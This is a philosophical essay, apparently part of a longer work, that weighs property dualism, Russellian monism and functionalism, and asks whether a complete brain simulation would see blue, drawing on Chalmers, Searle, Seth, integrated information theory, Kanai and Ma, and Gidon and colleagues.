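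Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, distinguish two kinds of fit between experience and behaviour. In normative harmony, pain gives people a reason to avoid what they in fact avoid, and seeing something round gives them a reason to reach for it as they do. In semantic harmony, experiences make people's reports about them true. A common cause in the brain isn't enough to explain why the reports match the experiences. A common cause would explain why a machine buzzed whenever it printed "LOUD" and crunched whenever it printed "HIGH". But if the machine made a loud noise with "LOUD" and a high one with "HIGH", we would also want to know why the sounds matched the words.

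For colour, a swap like the one Locke imagined would not make anyone's reports false, because each man's "blue" would refer to how blue things look to him. A swap could more easily make judgements of similarity false. Only 16 of the 40,320 ways of labelling the eight colours kept neighbouring colours next to each other on the ring in V4. If every pairing of brain states with hues were equally likely, the chance of such a good fit would be 1 in 2,520.

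But there is no reason to think the pairings are equally likely. A smooth law, such as the direct law, automatically keeps neighbouring colours together, while a law that scrambled them would need a long list of pairings. So if basic laws are simple, as Chalmers expects, the fit between colours and reports about their similarity isn't very surprising. Cutter and Crummett argue that the simplest laws would be useless, such as a law that gave every physical state the same experience of a buzzing noise. That is a fair point, but a dualist can take it as given that experiences vary. Pain is a harder case, because a law that inverted pain and pleasure looks no more complicated than the actual one.

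Cutter and Crummett ask us to imagine a mind with no body that feels exactly what a torture victim feels. Its experience is surely bad, even though it has no behaviour. This counts against the view that pain is bad only because we try to avoid it, and that whatever we avoided would therefore be bad. I find this persuasive about pain, though it relies on a case that many physicalists consider impossible.

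Cutter and Crummett take this harmony as evidence for God. If you consider theism a tenth as likely as atheism before thinking about harmony, and harmony is 50 times as likely under theism as under atheism, then theism becomes five times as likely as atheism (50 × 1/10 = 5). The result depends on the 50, which is their illustrative figure, and on the claim that a God would want harmony. The philosopher Adam Pautz, who finds the problem deeply troubling, asks why we shouldn't infer a cheese-loving God from all the cheese on earth, or a suffering-loving one from the suffering.

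The *Scientific American* article proposes laws that work towards future goals, one of which could be the match between experience and behaviour. The philosopher Philip Goff told Premier Unbelievable, a Christian discussion site, that he prefers to think "matter itself is inherently rational". *Consciousness, Harmony, Anthropic Reasoning* defends a reply based on the fact that we can observe only worlds that contain observers like us. It also notes that Mørch and Bradford Saad treat harmony as an argument against the loose connection between physical events and experiences. If physical events had to come with the experiences they do, the match between them would not be luck.

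The last reply seems the most promising to me, because the coincidence arises only if we allow the pairings to vary. But it also removes what separates this option from the others, and it needs an account of why pain must come with avoidance. Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, raises a further question for anyone who keeps the laws: why do they apply to anything that exists? A law that gave experiences only to some arrangement of matter that never occurs would leave the universe without any experience.

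### Blue as the inside of physics

Russellian monists try to give the look of blue a causal role without breaking any physical law. Russell noted in 1927 that physics leaves open what has the powers of mass and charge. Experience is the only case in which we seem to know what a property is in itself, not just what it does. So experiences, or simpler ingredients of them, may be what has the powers that physicists describe. On the panpsychist version, the ingredients are themselves very simple experiences, and there is some experience almost everywhere.

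The person's words would then have only one set of causes, which would include the look of blue. Porter's reverse monism takes this approach, so Porter can hold both that experiences help to cause what people do and that physics needs no new forces. Chalmers also says he is most drawn to this way of avoiding epiphenomenalism, but he admits that it doesn't remove the paradox, since anyone can still explain the person's words from the structure without mentioning the inner natures.

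One version of this option holds that experiences are built from qualities underlying the basic physical properties. Physicists need only a short list of these properties, such as mass, charge and spin, while people can distinguish perhaps a million colours, as well as many sounds, smells and pains. Philosophers call the difficulty of getting so many qualities from so few ingredients the palette problem. A few ingredients can sometimes produce great variety, as when a screen makes most colours from three kinds of light. But that works because of how cones respond to mixtures, and nobody has shown that experiences mix as lights do. Orange does look both reddish and yellowish, but a pure blue doesn't look like a mixture of anything, and no mixture of colours would produce a smell.

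A Russellian monist can answer that the ingredients are nothing like colours, but that many of them in the right arrangement make up the look of blue. This might be true, but then we know as little about how the ingredients make blue as we knew about how neurons do. Alternatively, there could be many more kinds of inner nature than kinds of physical property, with electrons that behave identically but differ inside. This gives a bigger palette of ingredients, but nothing physical could reveal which kind was where, and the harmony problem comes back.

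The view also faces the combination problem, the question of how countless tiny experiences could add up to one person's experience of a whole blue patch. The psychologist William James gave an early version in 1890. If twelve men are each given one word of a sentence, and each thinks of his word as hard as he likes, nobody will be thinking of the whole sentence. *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism*, a thesis from Durham University, defends the view as the best available solution even with this problem unsolved.

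Porter's version might avoid some of this, since it starts with a whole experience and looks for the physical thing it is identical to. That thing is hard to find because neuroscientists describe the brain as billions of separate cells, while the patch looks like one smooth expanse of blue.

### What the laws would and would not tell us

Lycan, a materialist, argues in *Giving Dualism its Due* that the standard objections to dualism are not very convincing, and that the arguments for materialism fail as well. He is right that none of the objections is a refutation, but they do show a difficulty for each version. An epiphenomenalist has to accept that how blue looks has no effect on how a person describes it. An interactionist has to hold that non-physical properties affect the physical world, although physics has so far found no such effects. A Russellian monist relies on ingredients that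 nobody has identified.

The dualist can answer the question "why does this state come with blue and not green?" by appealing to a basic law that links the state to blue. But no one has found such a law, which weakens the answer. The direct law is only a toy example, since its scale was the experience of a judge who already sees blue. A real law would also have to refer to the look of blue somehow, and Horst's Martian could memorise it without learning what that look is like.

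## Whether the simulation itself would see blue

Almost everyone would agree that an atom-for-atom copy of the person would see blue when it looked at the patch. (Dretske, who thought that experience needs an evolutionary history, is an exception.) But making the copy would explain nothing about colour experience, whereas we might learn a great deal from a simulation about how blue looks even if nothing looked blue to it. Whether the simulation would see blue is therefore a separate question from whether it would explain colour experience, and many of the arguments about it concern how close a simulation comes to being a copy.

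### Pipes and storms

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room, using a rulebook to match Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of them. Some critics said that the man was running the wrong program, and that a program that copied a Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse, would understand Chinese.

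Searle answered by giving the man a system of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, water flows through the pipes in the pattern of the speaker's brain signals, and an answer in Chinese comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. He argued that the pipes reproduce the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to produce mental states.

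The complete simulation could also run on a system of pipes and valves, and most people find it hard to believe that such a system could see blue. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it is just as hard to believe that a mass of neurons could, yet it does. We are also bad at picturing 86 billion pipes with thousands of valves each, and probably imagine a much smaller system.

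Searle also made a well-known comparison with the weather, writing that nobody supposes "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched". Bishop and Nasuto (2026) quote the remark in *From Maps to Metabolism* and count it among the forerunners of their case against conscious computers. However, a computer that simulates adding really does add, so the comparison supports Searle only if seeing blue is more like rain than like adding, which is the point in dispute.

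The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that computers could be conscious, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for it. Simulating rain doesn't produce real rain, because rain requires water. Some people reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, but as Seth says, this assumes that the simulated person feels anything.

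### The wiring of the computer

Supporters of integrated information theory, who identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects, think the simulation would not see blue. They look at the causes and effects among the computer's physical parts, whatever program it is running. In a brain, cells act on one another directly and all at once. An ordinary computer fetches the numbers for some of the simulated cells, works out the new values, stores them and moves on to the next batch. The theory's supporters expect such a machine to have very little integrated information because, as *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains, what a transistor does next depends on only a tiny part of the rest.

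Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed pairs of small systems made of units that are either on or off. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that perfectly simulated the other. By the calculations of integrated information theory, the two did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three even simpler systems that count coins in the same way but have different cause–effect structures.

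The examples show what follows from the theory, so they are only as persuasive as the theory is. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) accepts this, and argues that the answer will depend on which theory best explains human consciousness, however sophisticated machines become. If integrated information theory is right, the computer's wiring prevents the simulation from seeing blue. Engineers could build a silicon machine that sees blue, provided that its parts affected one another as neurons do.

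### Living cells

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle used the name for a somewhat different view. Seth thinks that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is made of, as a computer's software can be separated from its hardware. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signalling also helps keep them alive. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, spreads through cell membranes, and a silicon substitute would have to detect it in an enormous number of places.

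These are good reasons to think that a complete simulation would be very hard to build. They don't show that it would lack experience, because a complete simulation includes, by definition, every detail that affects what other parts of the brain do, including nitric oxide and chemical damage. Seth also notes that a digital computer can only approximate processes that vary continuously. If tiny differences in those processes mattered, the complete simulation might need another kind of machine.

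Seth's stronger point is that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. On his account, perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and brains first made such guesses to regulate the body. This regulation extends to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. If experience depends on this regulation, a computer has none, because nothing in the machine dies when the numbers representing a cell's health go wrong.

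The argument is more convincing for hunger or fear than for blue. Seth says that emotional experience is shaped by how well the body is doing, whereas vision is mostly about working out what is there. He would answer that seeing still grew out of the need to stay alive. That may be true, but it leaves open whether a state that no longer served that purpose would stop looking blue. Seth presents his case as grounds for doubting functionalism, not as a disproof.

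### Who decides what a computer computes?

Lerchner (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, that a physical object does not compute by itself. The voltages in a computer vary continuously, and there is no computation until someone with experiences, whom Lerchner calls a mapmaker, divides them into a finite set of meaningful states.

A single logic gate illustrates the worry. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If low stands for 1 and high for 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. The gate's physical properties don't favour either reading. Porter doubted for a similar reason that a simulated brain would have experiences.

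In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, under a suitable reading, every ordinary physical object runs every finite program. Suppose a program takes a machine through the states A, B, A. A wall is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, say w1, then w2, then w3. If we let "A" mean "w1 or w3" and "B" mean "w2", the wall has run the program. In principle we could do the same for the simulation of the person's brain. So if running the simulation were enough to see blue, the wall would see blue too.

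Searle also held that a thing computes only relative to an observer who interprets it as computing. Whether the patch looks blue to the person doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so on this argument seeing blue can't consist in computing.

The usual answer is that the wall never ran the program. If the program also says "go from A to C if the patch turns green", a machine running it would have gone to C had the patch turned green, but this isn't true of the wall. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, therefore require the match between program and machine to hold for all the relevant inputs and disturbances, including ones that never happen. They also count only what stays the same when the labels change. The gate passes this test because the same physical conditions lead to the same output whichever reading we choose.

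Bishop and Nasuto object that, even with this answer to Putnam, somebody still has to choose where the system ends and which physical states count as the same. But a neuroscientist makes the same choices in deciding that a neuron has fired, and nobody concludes that whether a neuron fires depends on the observer. The answer seems good enough, although it makes what a system *would* do part of what it is, which causes a problem later in the argument. Lerchner thinks an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical make-up, but never because of its program.

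### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers has the best-known argument that the right organisation is enough for conscious experience. His principle of organisational invariance states that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. The grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain.

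The principle concerns the laws of our world. Chalmers still thinks that zombies are conceivable, and he combines the principle with property dualism.

Suppose that a silicon system with a person's exact organisation would have no experience. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron, and so on, until the whole brain is silicon. By assumption, the person's experience is gone by the end, so it must have disappeared during the replacements.

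If replacing neurons with chips one at a time eliminated colour experience, the experience would either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron would switch a whole field of experience on and off, and Chalmers points out that no known basic law contains a jump like that. To examine fading, he imagines someone halfway through the replacement, called Joe, watching a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, and Joe says so because his functional organisation hasn't changed, but he experiences a tepid pink. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that the chips preserve experience.

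The blue of the patch would grow paler while the person went on calling it "a little darker than the sky".

In Searle's version of the same operation, you realise that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in the head could account for the panic. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when you were calm, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are panicking. This seems right, unless beliefs can vary independently of everything that happens in the head.

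### The switch

Joe's case doesn't rule out a silicon brain that experiences colours differently from the original, so Chalmers needs another argument for that. If an experience of red shifted gradually to blue as chips replaced neurons, the people at the intermediate stages could still tell all the colours apart and be right about their differences.

1. Suppose a person sees red when looking at an apple, and a silicon system with the same organisation sees blue.
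2. Line up the brains in between, with 10% replaced, 20% replaced and so on. Ten steps too small to notice can't lead from red to blue, so somewhere two neighbours have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts.
3. Take the earlier of those two brains and install the other's extra silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.
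4. Flip the switch several times. The colour of the apple changes back and forth in front of the person's eyes.
5. The organisation is the same in both positions, so the person doesn't start, remark on the change or even pause.

Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia". He thinks it extremely implausible that a rational person paying full attention could miss such a change, and concludes that the silicon system sees red too.

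The replacement argument assumes that rational, attentive people can notice when their experience changes a great deal. According to Seth, Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on what a brain is made of, it will change as the chips go in, but the person need not experience it as a change. Psychologists have found that people often miss large changes in what is in front of them. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, participants failed to notice that most of a scene had gone grey.

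Those participants were attending to something else, though, and all of them saw the grey once they knew where to look. The person in Chalmers's thought experiment is staring at the apple, so the experiments don't refute the premise.

Its weakness is that noticing, as Chalmers uses the word here, is a matter of organisation. To notice a change is to judge that something is different, and perhaps to remember how it was. Two circuits with the same function must produce the same judgements whatever happens to the experience. The premise therefore rules out, from the start, any large difference in experience without a difference in organisation. Someone who thinks experience depends on living cells will accept the premise for ordinary changes, which always affect the organisation, and reject it for this one. Chalmers admits the argument isn't a proof. He is sure that anyone who had the operation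 would report a steady red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But an opponent who rejects the premise would expect the same report.

Chalmers does show that rejecting the premise raises a problem. The molecules in anyone's brain change constantly while the cells go on doing the same jobs. If the material matters, Chalmers asks, how do we know that our colours aren't changing all the time? An opponent can answer that replacing one molecule with another of the same kind is a much smaller change than replacing a neuron with a chip. Chalmers is also too quick to say that organisation is the only principled place to draw a line between changes that affect experience and changes that don't, since Seth could draw it at life and integrated information theorists at causal structure.

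*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) applies the scenario to integrated information theory and concludes that the theory cannot explain how anyone could notice such a change. This is a real difficulty, but the theory's supporters can accept it because they already separate what a system is from what it does.

Chalmers also lists some loopholes. The switch can't test Dretske's view that an experience depends on a system's history. It also can't rule out tiny shifts between neighbouring shades, changes at the unattended edges of vision, or an effect of running the whole system faster or slower. Chalmers finds none of these possibilities attractive.

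The argument so far concerns a brain with a chip for every neuron, which is not what most people mean by a computer simulation. To extend it, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the neuron's job. He then has fewer and fewer people do the work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does it all with marks on paper. This is close to how a single processor and its memory simulate a brain. If each step preserves the organisation, the argument covers the complete simulation too. Those who accept Findlay and colleagues' argument will object that the organisation is lost when one person takes over the work of several neurons.

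### Which organisation the computer has

Kanai and Ma try to distinguish a computer that has the brain's organisation from one that only describes it. A machine *simulates* a brain if an observer can interpret its states as representing the brain's. It *realises* the brain's organisation if the matching states are real differences inside the machine that affect one another in the right ways. It *duplicates* the brain if it also shares the brain's material. On their view, a simulation that only describes the brain is not enough for consciousness, and duplication is sufficient but not necessary.

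They illustrate realisation with a toy system that has two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1. Otherwise y becomes 0. An observer sees only x. If x starts at 0, y starts at 1, and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the observer sees 0, 1, 1, 1.

A lookup table that stores the right output for every series of inputs would also give 0, 1, 1, 1. But if somebody sets y to 0 after the first step, the observer of the toy system sees 0, 1, 0, 1 instead. The table has no y to change, so it does not have the same organisation, even though its ordinary outputs are identical. Researchers looking for fakes like the walking "digital sphinx" would use the same kind of test.

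The complete simulation would pass this test, because if researchers altered one simulated neuron, the others would respond as the person's neurons would. Researchers still dispute whether the simulated neurons are the computer's own parts. Integrated information theorists count the hardware elements as the parts. Kanai and Ma object that this is also an outsider's choice, and that combinations of those elements might better capture the computer's own organisation. Integrated information theorists also hold that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, whereas Kanai and Ma allow that there might be several. Kanai and Ma admit that these positions are substantive, not neutral.

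Their main theorem is that if experience depends only on this organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same experience. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also challenge anyone who denies that the simulation sees blue to name the causal structure it lacks. Seth and the integrated information theorists have each named one, so the challenge has more force against people who rely on the storm analogy.

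### Replaying a recording

Putnam's wall failed to run the program because of what it would have done if the patch had turned green. It is odd that a present experience should depend on events that never happen, and a group of neuroscientists has used this to pose a puzzle for functionalists.

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) begins with a thought experiment in which researchers record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to say so. Next they force each of her neurons to repeat its recorded spikes, and she presses the button again. They repeat the replay after blocking her synapses, and again after removing her visual cortex. Because the recording drives every neuron, the firing is the same each time. If firing is enough for experience, then neurons scattered around a laboratory could see green. A functionalist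 can avoid this conclusion by saying that the experience ended as soon as the recording took over, since the neurons had stopped affecting one another.

That reply does not work against the later study. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a brain with five neurons, each receiving signals from three of the others. Two input nodes represented the relay station between the eye and the cortex. Green light switched on both nodes, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light switched on at most one node, and only one neuron fired.

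They recorded the voltages during the green light and replayed them through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that measures a neuron's voltage and injects current only to correct a difference from a target. When they showed a red light with the clamp set to the green recording, the clamp supplied the missing input, and all the neurons fired as they had for green.

Then they showed a green light with the clamp still set to green. The neurons' own activity matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current. Each neuron affected the others just as it would have without the clamp. But no other pattern of activity was possible, because the clamp would have corrected any departure from the recording. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser".

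This creates the following puzzle.

1. Whether a system has a particular functional organisation depends partly on what it would do in other conditions.
2. The clamp changes what the network would do in other conditions, so it changes the organisation.
3. If experience depends on organisation, the clamp can change or abolish the experience of green.
4. But while the light is green, the clamp does nothing to the neurons.

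The five neurons show that the set-up is coherent, but they don't affect the strength of the puzzle. The argument would be the same for a whole brain.

A functionalist could give up step 1, but would then have to accept that the wall sees blue. Or they could accept that the experience changes. Something can make a difference without doing anything, as a locked door makes a room a prison even if nobody tries the handle. But an experience, unlike being a prisoner, seems to be something that goes on in a person. Gidon and colleagues mention a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that also counts against the view that the experience changes. A hidden device will make a man commit an immoral act if he wavers. He commits the act without wavering, so the device does nothing, and Frankfurt concluded that the man is fully responsible. If an idle device can't take away responsibility, it is hard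 to see how it could take away the look of green.

The most promising reply is to deny step 2. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Similarly, each neuron keeps its own tendency to respond to its inputs, and if the light changed, the clamp would hide that tendency without removing it. Kanai and Ma say something like this about an older puzzle, in which the philosopher Tim Maudlin added idle backup machinery to a device that was simply retracing a recorded run. On their view, machinery belongs to the organisation only if it is active in producing the present state, and the clamp isn't active while the light is green. When the light is red, the clamp does change what the neurons do, so it would be unsurprising if the experience changed too.

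Gidon and colleagues would answer that a red light now produces the pattern for green, so the system as a whole has a different organisation. The clamp is also constantly measuring every neuron, which makes it less idle than Maudlin's spare parts. The reply therefore needs a rule for where a system ends, and Bishop and Nasuto would ask who makes that rule. A natural rule is that something belongs to the system only if it is affecting the other parts. That seems defensible, but someone would have to check that it doesn't also exclude parts of an ordinary brain that happen to be quiet.

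Integrated information theorists face a similar oddity, since their theory implies that the clamp drastically reduces the network's integrated information. They can accept this more easily because they already hold that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they *could* affect others.

A recording would still not be as good as the complete simulation. Someone could store everything the simulation does while the person looks at the patch, and play it back. The recording would produce "blue, a little darker than the sky" at the right moment, but it would keep producing it even if the patch turned green.

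### The Nature article and its critic

In 2026 Seth, Block and Giulio Tononi published a joint article in *Nature*. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming quotes its conclusion that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. He reports that they argue from the difference between intelligence and consciousness, from problems with computational functionalism, and from theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. They agree only in part, because a lifeless machine with the brain's wiring could be conscious on Tononi's theory, but not on the view that only living things are conscious.

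Fleming mainly objects to their definition of intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". Under this definition, any ability that an experimenter could measure counts as intelligence, and so never as evidence of consciousness. Fleming adds that planning or imagination might depend on biology as much as consciousness does, and that researchers should test this case by case.

This is a fair criticism of real AI systems, because they can fail tests. Fleming's example of a simulacrum is a program that plays chess but fails badly when someone adds a row to the board. The complete simulation would never fail that way, because by definition it does whatever the person does, including planning, imagining and insisting that blue looks like something. No experiment on its behaviour could show which side is right, so in this case the choice does have to rest on argument.

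### What each view implies

Two people who believe in bridging laws may still disagree about whether the simulation would see blue, because one thinks the laws link experience to organisation and the other thinks they link it to living cells.

| View of the look of blue | Would the simulation see blue? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | In whatever sense the person does. Neither has a colour quality, and both are sure that they have one | Whether the computer's states really represent anything, or only do so for its users |
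| Bridging law as an identity with a functional organisation | Yes | Whether the computer realises the organisation or only describes it |
| Bridging law as an identity with a biological process | No | Whether that process has to happen in living cells |
| Bridging law as an identity with a cause–effect structure | Not on an ordinary computer, but perhaps on hardware wired like a brain | Whether the hardware elements are the right parts to count |
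| Bridging law as a law of nature | Yes if the law mentions only organisation, as Chalmers thinks. No if it mentions the material | Whether a large change in experience could go unnoticed |
| Property dualism, with qualities that do nothing | The same as for a law of nature, but seeing blue would have no effect on what the simulation said | The same |
| Property dualism, with qualities that move neurons | Not if the program contains only known physics, in which case it would also behave differently from the person | Whether a computer could have the extra properties, as well as numbers that stand for them |
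| Russellian monism | Unknown. Porter thinks not | Whether the inner natures of the computer's parts combine as those in a brain do |
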